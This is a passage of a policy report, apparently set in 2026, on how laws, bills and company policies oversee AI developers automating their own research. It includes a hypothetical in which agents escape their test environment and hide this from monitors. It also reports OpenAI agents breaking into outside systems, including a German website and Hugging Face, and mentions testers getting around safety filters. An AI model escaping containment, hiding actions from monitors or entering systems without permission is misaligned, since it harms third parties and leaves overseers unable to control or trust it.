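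Outside review gives the public its best chance of learning whether Anthropic has kept these promises. The reviewer, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, receives an almost unredacted Risk Report and publishes an opinion on both its reasoning and its redactions. Anthropic asks for this opinion within 30 days. But it is not entirely clear when a review is required. The list of duties includes a review of any Risk Report issued after the threshold is crossed, while a later section requires a full review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold. Anthropic had expressly declined to say that Mythos 5.2 had crossed it.

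The policy contains promises to delay development, but these also depend on a model having crossed the threshold or being about to cross it. They apply if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk of catastrophe. In a close race with less careful competitors, neither condition holds. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not committed to doing so.

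### The company as its own judge

The argument for leaving these decisions to companies is that they know the most and can act fastest. Anthropic has forecasts for models it has not yet built, while an outside body that relied on public benchmarks would have had to wait. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 without needing a hearing or a court order. Anthropic also declared its threshold met in the middle of a share sale, even though it could have defended a decision to wait.

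However, the declaration did not force Anthropic to pause, and most of the work it called for was already on the roadmap. Rapid progress may also attract investors, and a warning in a prospectus protects a company against later complaints that it hid a risk. The declaration is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if meeting a threshold required it to stop while competitors continued. Anthropic dropped that requirement in February 2026, before it ever applied.

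Another weakness is that Anthropic can revise the threshold itself. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic changed the research threshold three times between February and July 2026. It published and explained each change, but every change either raised the threshold or ruled out an easier way to meet it.

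Some internal checks limit this freedom. The Trust can elect most of the board and demand an outside review. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Reports, and staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, a third party examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were right. Outsiders who disagree can publish criticism, as METR did in November, but cannot make the company act on it.

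Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. That is a reason not to stop unilaterally, but it does not explain why a company should judge its own threshold. Anthropic concedes much of this to critics in its policy, where it writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

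## What do laws require, and what would pending bills add?

A company can rewrite its own safety framework but not a law. California and the European Union already have rules that touch on internal deployment, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. These rules mostly produce confidential reports about risk. None gives officials a clear power to halt work on a model that the company never releases. Bills in the US Congress would add outside checks and emergency orders, but none had become law by early December 2026.

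A hypothetical company is large enough for all of these rules to apply, and has offices in California and New York and customers in Europe. From 1 February to 31 May 2027, it uses a new model, which it never releases, to design that model's successor. The pace of research doubles. On 10 April, the company discovers that agents running on the model have left their test environment and hidden this from the company's monitors, though they have injured nobody. The successor goes on sale on 1 October.

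### California

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties than others. They must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another written schedule, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills.

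If the hypothetical company files at the end of each quarter, the office receives one summary on 31 March, two months into the run, and another on 30 June, a month after the run ends. Neither summary has to mention that the model is designing its successor. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that SB 53 does not specify what information about internal models a company should disclose. The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk, the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Doubling the pace of research is not such a risk in itself, so a company that considered the work safe could leave it out.

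The public would learn even less. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53*, companies submit the summaries confidentially, and California's public records law does not cover them. The first public document would be the transparency report on the successor, due by 1 October, which need not discuss the model that designed the successor. Legislators had considered more openness. The August 2025 version of the bill had a provision on publishing internal-use assessments, according to an analysis from Stanford Law School (2025).

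Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. The state can pass these reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But late amendments narrowed some types of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. The April escape injured nobody, so it would not count as a reportable loss of control. It might fall under a separate category for models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but the company would be the first to judge whether it does.

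SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not provide for routine checks of whether companies follow their frameworks. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares this to a law that requires companies to publish their accounts in a world without auditors. In early 2026, less than a day after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, an AI safety group, alleged on X that the release had broken SB 53. The dispute took place online because no trusted body existed to settle it.

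### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and agreed amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so it can cover models that are not on sale. Charnock and colleagues list RAISE among the laws that require companies to report privately to regulators on internal use.

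The amendments brought the Act close to California's law, but two differences matter here. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. New York's Department of Financial Services also gets broad powers to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use these powers to specify what the reports should contain, which California's law leaves open. The law firm Davis Polk adds that a new office in the department can accept federal rules as a substitute for the state's incident reporting.

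### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models mainly after a company places them on the market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point. Under the Act's preamble, a model should not count as on the market if a company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

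The hypothetical company could therefore argue that its unreleased model was outside the Act for all four months. A regulator might reply that designing the company's next product is essential to providing that product. The outcome would depend on how regulators and courts read the exemption.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models by the time they place it on the market. Measure 7.1 of the Code requires the report to describe how the company has used the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", as Charnock and colleagues quote it.

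No other rule in force in the EU, California or New York addresses so directly whether AI is building AI, but the measure concerns the model going on sale. On 1 October, the hypothetical company would have to describe how it uses the successor, but not how it used the unreleased model that designed it. The report might mention the unreleased model under another part of Measure 7.1, which calls for a high-level account of how the successor was developed. If the company had put the unreleased model on sale after the four-month run, its report on that model would have had to describe the design work.

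The AI Office might learn earlier that the successor existed. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meant for the market will need more than 10²⁵ operations of training. This notice would show that a large model was coming, but not who or what had designed it. The public would see, at most, a summary of the later safety report.

The possible penalties differ widely. California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation before passing SB 53. New York's cap is also $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, a less authoritative source, reports $3 million for repeat violations. For conduct its law covers, the EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover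 or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, this could reach $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

### Employees who report dangers

An employee could alert the authorities before any report was due. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The company may not punish them for this or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

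In the hypothetical case, a safety tester with good reason to fear a catastrophe could go to the attorney general in February, weeks before the first summary. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster may see the same evidence but lack this protection, because assessing risk is not part of the job. The amendments also removed contractors from SB 53's protections, according to the Assembly's analysis. The engineer and contractors would have to rely on more general employment law. New York's general whistleblower law covers more people, including contractors, and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

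SB 53 overrides confidentiality agreements when employees report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not when they talk to journalists or independent researchers. If the tester gave a newspaper details of the run, the company could sue for breach of contract and perhaps for disclosure of trade secrets, such as a training method unknown to competitors.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects whistleblowers who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. None of the laws described here prohibits using an unreleased model to design its successor, so an employee who considers that work legal but dangerous cannot count on the Act. They have to rely on protections like SB 53's, which cover only some staff and some dangers.

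The EU's AI Act extends EU whistleblower rules to reports of breaches of the Act, so reports of a danger that breaks no law may not be protected there either. US federal law could have gone further, because the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, had a part on whistleblower protections. The official summary of its successor, the FRONTIER Act, does not list any.

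### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In November, Pistillo and colleagues still described the FRONTIER Act as a proposal. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. According to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Democrats are set to control both chambers after that, which could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

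The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, would give these powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Large developers would have to send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months, unless the two agreed on another schedule. Developers would also have to pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and publish a redacted version.

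The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would face a stricter check. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge both whether their safeguards were adequate and whether they had followed their own rules. The organisation could see unredacted records and question staff, and it would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The bill expressly extends these assessments to internal use.

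But the standard for these assessments is vague. Safeguards count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor of the four-month run might have to weigh getting medical cures sooner against a small chance of losing control, with no agreed method for doing so.

The bill also defines an incident more broadly than California does. Any loss of control counts, even if it hurts no one, so the company would probably have to report the April escape. The table assumes that all the rules are fully in force and that the company files its summaries at the end of each quarter.

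| Rules | Regular reports covering the run | Deadline for reporting the April escape | First public document |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Confidential summaries on 31 March and 30 June | 25 April, if it counts as an incident | Report on the successor, 1 October |
| New York | Confidential reports to the state | 13 April, if it counts as an incident | Report on the successor, 1 October |
| EU | None on the unreleased model if the exemption applies; safety report on the successor by 1 October | None if the exemption applies | Possibly a summary of the safety report |
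| FRONTIER Act | Confidential summaries on 31 March and 30 June; an independent assessment at least every six months | 13 April | Redacted yearly audit, or the report on the successor if that comes first |

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. If the Secretary issued one on 14 April, it could stop the hypothetical run until 29 May, two days before its planned end. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The penalty for breaking an order could reach $10 million per violation per day, ten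 times the maximum for breaking the reporting rules.

These powers would take time to set up. If the bill became law on 1 February 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 31 July to create the reporting channel, two months after the hypothetical run had ended. The first yearly audits would not be due until February 2028. The largest companies would have a year from the first licence to hire a verification organisation. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, those companies could wait until at least the end of July 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, criticises the bill for doing little to establish the office that would carry out this work.

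Other bills are narrower. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to Pistillo and colleagues. They also cite a bipartisan bill on monitoring self-improving AI systems, which Representative George Whitesides introduced in August 2026.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill has the same basic parts as the FRONTIER Act but gives the government less power over models and the people who evaluate them. The table draws on the description of the bill in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

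| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model? | The Secretary of Commerce, with a hearing and court review available to the company | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| Who can evaluate a company? | For the largest companies, organisations with a government licence, which the government can revoke | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department |
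| How soon must evaluators report an imminent risk? | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| What happens to state laws? | Override of state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Override of some state laws on the same subjects |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft would prevent any agency or official other than the Commerce Department from trying to suspend one. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The main difference is that the Secretary could act first under the FRONTIER Act and defend the decision afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would require a court to agree before anything stopped. A court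 hearing would give companies more protection against a government that wanted to favour a competitor, but the four-month run could end before the court ruled.

The lack of licensing also drew criticism. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI said that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, Stanciuc reports. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but they could still choose a more lenient evaluator next time. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft had made him "viscerally angry".

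Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put months-old policy ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything the company wanted. He said some newer ideas, such as those about pacing, were not ready to become law. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that such a draft is a starting point for negotiation, so a weak one signals that Anthropic would accept a weak law. Anthropic told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

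### Federal override and the United Kingdom

Both bills would replace some state rules. The June discussion draft would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while the summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no time limit. That summary says states could not impose "new" obligations on certain subjects, but it also names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill as the laws at issue. The summary therefore leaves unclear how much of the existing laws would survive.

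A single national rule would spare companies from filing different reports in different states, and it would cover companies outside the states that have acted. But states have been testing different approaches, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, and overriding their laws would end much of that. Whether the public gains depends on what replaces those laws. The FRONTIER Act would add independent assessments that neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires and let state attorneys general receive the confidential reports, but a weaker federal law could leave outsiders with less than they have now.

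The United Kingdom has no law that would require a report on the four-month run. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated AI bill, and that the government is seeking those principles through a proposed compact. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. British officials test some AI systems, but they depend on companies' cooperation. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute access to unreleased versions of their safety filters, and that government testers found ways around them.

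### Are such rules premature, and do they favour large firms?

Hyperdimensional argues that governments should not yet set technical standards for automated AI research, because nobody knows which safeguards work best and officials who guessed wrong might make companies less safe. On this view, the state laws are partly stronger for letting companies write their own frameworks. Early drafts of SB 53 and RAISE required audits but did not say who would perform them or how auditors would qualify, and Hyperdimensional says legislators were probably right to remove those provisions.

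This is a better argument against fixed standards than against reporting, because a government does not need to know the best safeguard to ask whether a company is using an unreleased model to design the next one. The February 2026 Hyperdimensional essay itself predicts that independent checks of companies' claims will become appropriate within a year or two. Pistillo and colleagues cite a law on independent verification organisations that California passed in September 2026.

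Reporting and audits also cost money, and a large company can bear a fixed cost more easily than a small one. Hyperdimensional estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average, but warns that AI audits could still keep new companies out. Large developers might also win over their auditors, or lobby alongside them for rules that discourage competitors. When the June draft came out, industry critics objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

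The FRONTIER Act ties its duties to a company's size. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill would focus on a handful of companies and spare start-ups. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, notes that companies below the top tier could use an auditor without a full government licence.

Size is a poor guide to the danger posed by a developer whose product is research. To count as large under the bill, a developer needs both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A well-funded start-up that used its models only internally and sold nothing would not have to report on that use, however much it spent, because it would have no revenue. Recursive Superintelligence, which had raised more than $650 million by July 2026, could fall below both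 thresholds. The bill would let the Under Secretary raise these thresholds but not lower them, even if better software let developers build equally capable models for less money.

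## Why does scrutiny lag behind the stakes?

By the autumn of 2026, fear of losing control of AI was a major political subject in the United States, but officials there still had no clear power to halt work on a model that its developer never releases. Verification had also lagged behind attention. The best-supported explanation is that most oversight begins when a company releases a model, after much of the research is over. Competition between companies and between countries helps explain why lawmakers have not changed this.

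### How attention grew in 2026

Early in the year, few people outside the industry took self-improving AI seriously. *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, said that anyone who raised the subject in Washington or Westminster would probably meet "chuckles and Skynet jokes". (Skynet is the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.) The subject reached more people in June, when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. A day later, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) described the essay as viral.

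The larger surge came in September. On the 4th, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May and that company officials had kept quiet about it for weeks (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Within days, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that almost everyone there and at OpenAI saw a decent chance that their systems could "kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that the companies were not acting responsibly (Merchant, 2026, *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*). "Almost everyone" was Coxon's impression rather than a survey result, but other safety researchers also spoke out, including some still at the two companies. Evan Hubinger, an alignment scientist at Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within a decade, a figure that Houser (2026) mocks in *The Other AIs*.

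Before that, in early 2026, Caitlin Kalinowski had left OpenAI's robotics team over other dangers, namely surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation.

Coxon's warning quickly reached Congress. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". Senator Bernie Sanders called a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, with Hinton, Cotra and Max Tegmark as speakers, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Three days after the briefing, the Associated Press published its explainer on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which Anthony Aguirre, head of the non-profit Future of Life Institute (FLI), called the pursuit of RSI "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". On 28 September,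 Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported that AI pioneers and executives had warned of an intelligence explosion.

Much of this attention went to rogue agents and human extinction, and research automation came up only in connection with them. On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had left OpenAI, used his five minutes to explain that the companies plan to automate AI research. He put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 50% (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). People would then resemble the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was happening.

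### What the polls asked

Public opinion changed less than the news coverage did. The share of poll respondents who said AI was moving too fast was 59% in January (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), 71% in May (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026), and 64% in September (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The polls used different samples and wording, so these figures do not form a trend, but they show that concern was already high before Coxon resigned.

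Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a better comparison, because Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

Pollsters have hardly asked about self-improving AI. FLI's *AI Principles* (2026) included it in one question. Other polls covered related subjects. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports polling on superintelligence, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about regulation in a survey.

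| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, via RealClearPolling | January | Voters | Pace of AI | 59% too quick, 33% right, 6% too slow |
| FLI | 19–20 February | 1,004 likely voters, online | Agreement that nobody should design AI able to copy itself, "autonomously self-improve", prevent people from shutting it down, or control weapons of mass destruction | 62% strongly agree, 14% somewhat agree, 18% not sure, 6% disagree |
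| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March | 1,330 adult citizens | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 65% "too little" |
| Economist/YouGov, via Tech Newsday | May | Americans | Pace of AI | 71% too fast |
| AP-NORC, via Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Pace of AI in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Bryson Gillette, via Mousicos | End of September | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI that is "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% opposed |
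| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

The FLI result is weak evidence of opposition to self-improving AI. Its question combined four things, so someone who objected only to AI controlling nuclear weapons would probably have agreed. Respondents had also just read several pairs of statements contrasting human control with faster progress, and FLI campaigns on the issue. None of the polls in the table measured whether people knew that companies were trying to automate AI research.

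### What the attention changed

The surge in September produced few new checks. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, said Sam Altman had declined an invitation to its hearing (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Members of Congress had returned from their summer recess to urgent warnings about AI, but they agreed on little about whether or how to act (eNCA, 2026, *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act*). By the end of September, a bipartisan safety bill had stalled. Mousicos reports that President Trump held a summit with AI company leaders, but that Congress had passed no federal AI law by the end of October.

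On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face incident. It asked for an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit". Even if the court granted the order, OpenAI could continue automating its research.

Outside verification grew in 2026, but the September alarm did not cause it, since METR had begun its work at Anthropic on 12 August and California's reporting law had taken effect in January. Disclosure came faster than verification. Anthropic published its measurements within days of Amodei's call for a slowdown, but these were the company's own figures.

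Some of this gap is ordinary delay, since alarm can spread in a week and a law takes months or years. Three months of inaction doesn't mean Congress will never act. But the delay matters more than usual because OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, only 15 months after December 2026.

### Most oversight begins at release

The best-supported explanation for the lag is that most rules start to apply when a company releases a model. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research done before a model goes on the market, and California and New York first require a public report when a company releases a model. A company can therefore use an unreleased model for months before it has to explain anything to the public.

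The public learned of the German website incident only months later, from journalists. The July escape was harder to keep quiet because the agents had broken into another company's systems. If the agents in either case had done damage only inside OpenAI, outsiders might never have found out.

Lawmakers chose when the current rules apply and could choose differently. California already requires developers to submit confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a law can cover a model before its release. The timing explains why current rules miss so much of the research, but there must be other reasons lawmakers have not extended them.

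### The comparison with dangerous pathogens

Governments have reviewed some risky research before it begins. In 2011, two teams of virologists reported making versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2017, after years of dispute over such work, the US Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review for projects likely to make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous.

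Specialists weighed a project's risks and benefits before the department paid for it. They asked whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. The department could then refuse funding or attach conditions. In May 2025, President Trump paused federal funding for dangerous research of this kind and ordered a new policy.

A similar system for AI might require a company to get approval before using agents to design a new model. But the US government had leverage over the virologists because it paid for their work, and frontier AI companies pay for their own. (Privately funded virus research largely escaped the 2017 review for the same reason.)

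Research on self-improving AI is also harder to review one experiment at a time than virus research. A virologist can describe a single experiment on one virus in a grant application, while an AI company's agents may run thousands of experiments and revise them along the way. Any acceleration comes from all of them together, so reviewers would have no obvious experiment to refuse. They could more easily review a company's plan for a whole development cycle, but they would still have to judge how dangerous faster research might be, and experts disagree about that.

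### Competition and commercial secrecy

Competition is the second most important reason scrutiny lags, because it discourages companies and governments from changing the rules. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Nolan reports that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead.

Competition discourages some kinds of openness more than others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published something about research automation between September and October 2026, and Anthropic encouraged its competitors to share similar figures. Figures that show rapid progress may attract customers and investors. Companies have much less reason to disclose a method that others could copy or an accident that makes them look careless.

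Governments worry about competition too. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage. Senators at the September hearing split over the same question. Voters seem to care less about competition. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But people can want both, and the pollsters did not ask which they would give up.

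Commercial secrecy ranks third among the causes and results partly from competition. METR's assessment is the clearest example, since Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence from readers to avoid helping competitors. But tax inspectors and bank supervisors routinely examine confidential records without publishing them. A government could give AI inspectors the same access, so the need for secrecy does not explain why no such inspectors exist.

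### No agreed measure

The lack of an agreed measure ranks fourth among the reasons. The newsletter *Transformer* pointed out early in the year that even the companies struggle to measure how far automation has gone. METR's later analyses of the same index produced estimates ranging from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. This makes it hard to write a law that takes effect once progress reaches a particular speed, because the company and the regulator could each choose an analysis that suits them.

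The companies also define RSI differently, which makes scrutiny harder. A senator who asks whether RSI has begun could get a truthful "yes" from one company and a truthful "no" from another that works in the same way.

But weak scrutiny also contributes to poor measurement. Researchers cannot develop a common measure without data from several companies, and the companies hold those data. GovAI, a research organisation, has proposed several metrics that governments could support. A law could also require companies to report basic facts, such as which models they use for research, before anyone agrees on how to calculate the speedup.

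### Too few qualified people

A shortage of skilled staff ranks fifth, mainly because there is little direct evidence for it, though OpenAI's proposal for federal law allowed for the possibility that government testers would miss deadlines because they lacked staff or hardware. The companies also recruit from the small group of people who could examine them. A METR employee who worked on the Anthropic assessment had turned down a job at Anthropic. When Anthropic launched a research institute in March 2026 to inform the public about powerful AI, it hired the economist Anton Korinek and people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

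The number of people needed may be small, however. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks:

2.5 × 11 = 27.5 weeks of one person's work

Repeating it every quarter at three companies would take 330 weeks of work a year, or about seven full-time staff. A proper inspection would need more, because METR did not test the unreleased models or verify how Anthropic divides its computing power. Even several times as many people would be a small government office. The difficulty is finding people who understand frontier research but have no ties to the companies, and then giving them a right of access, without which they would have little to inspect.

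### Money, marketing and science fiction

The sixth-ranked reason is that the people who know most about automated research often have a financial interest in how others see it. Nolan notes that *When AI builds itself* appeared a week after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, when investors valued the company at $965 billion. By November, it was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Salvaggio. Some observers suspected that the June warning was partly meant to create excitement. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of using talk of safety to push for rules that would slow its rivals, which the company denies.

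In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of adults shared this distrust, saying they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust should make people want more outside checks, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Distrust therefore does little to explain why the checks are missing, and lobbying may matter more. *Transformer* cited reports that a group including lobbyists for OpenAI had paid for luxury trips on which congressional staff toured AI companies.

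By late 2026, the weakest explanation for the lag is that the subject sounds like science fiction. That probably mattered early in the year, when *Terminator* jokes were still common, but ridicule could hardly be the main reason for inaction once senators were holding hearings on rogue AI. In a February survey of US adults for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29% named chatbots as the technology that first came to mind when they thought about AI, and only 8% named robots or science fiction. Someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot may not picture thousands of copies running experiments inside a company.

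### Does self-improving AI already get too much attention?

Some critics think that self-improving AI already gets too much attention. Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, argues that AI will not exterminate humanity and that what the big companies are doing now is bad enough. Houser sees the September alarm as more hype, which brings the companies funding by making their products seem immensely powerful. A slowdown might also benefit some of the companies. If Salvaggio is right that self-improvement will soon run into technical limits, time spent preparing for it could be better spent on existing harms.

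Many voters worry more about those harms. Quinnipiac found that 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. In another poll, reported by RealClearPolling, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses.

There is little evidence so far that RSI has drawn effort away from these problems. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres featured prominently in major races before the November elections. Houser concedes that the alarm has led more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation, and Merchant thinks fear of extinction could strengthen the wider movement against the companies. Some remedies would serve both causes. At the September hearing, Hawley suggested making developers pay for damage their systems cause, which would apply both to the Hugging Face break-in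 and to a future disaster.

Unlike the sceptics, Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that the public pays far too little attention, because people think of AI companies mainly as makers of consumer products. She writes that the companies' main project is increasingly to automate their own research. OpenAI, for example, reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. As agents take over the work, people would be left reading AI-written reports that arrive faster than they can finish them, and would not have enough attention to supervise it all.

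Anthropic's figures support Piper's point about attention, since people there already read only about 50 of the 100,000 agent transcripts flagged each week. But the title of her essay goes further than the evidence. The companies plan to reduce people's role, but OpenAI has written that whether to proceed must depend on its ability "to preserve human control". Piper argues that OpenAI cannot do both, but that is a prediction about the technology, not a description of the plan. She also dates the plan to "next spring", a year before OpenAI's target for an automated researcher.

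The sceptics and Piper agree that outsiders should not rely on what the companies say about themselves. Independent checks could expose exaggeration, and if research is accelerating as fast as the companies report, the checks would give people more time to respond. The sceptics' suspicion of hype is therefore a good reason to give RSI fewer headlines, but not to leave the research unchecked.

Piper is also convinced that people would try to stop the companies if they understood the plan. The polls suggest that many would want to slow them down. 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted US companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. But those questions did not describe automated research. A pollster could test Piper's claim by briefly explaining OpenAI's 2028 target, then asking people whether they had known about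 it and what they wanted done.

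## What should companies be made to report?

Five proposals set out what AI companies might have to report about automating their own research. They come from GovAI, Apollo Research, METR, a team at the training programme MATS Research, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Most figures companies publish today show how much work AI does. The most useful items in the proposals would show whether people still catch the AI's mistakes and can stop it in time, and companies have little reason to publish that information voluntarily.

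### Output and oversight

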